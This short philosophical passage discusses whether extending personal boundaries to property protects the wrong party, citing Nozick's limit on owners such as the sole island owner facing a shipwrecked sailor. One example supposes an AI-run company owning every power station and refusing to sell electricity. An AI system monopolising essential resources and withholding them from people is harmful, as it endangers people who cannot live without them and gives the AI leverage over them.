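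Extending boundaries to property can also protect the wrong party. If a man owns the only well, the well is inside his boundary, and a thirsty neighbour who drinks without permission is the violator. Likewise, if an AI-run company owned every power station and refused to sell electricity, anyone who took electricity without permission would be the violator. Nozick avoids this result by limiting the owner's rights from the start. He would not let the owner of the only island in an area order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. A boundary that included property would need a similar limit on what owners may withhold from people who can't live without it.
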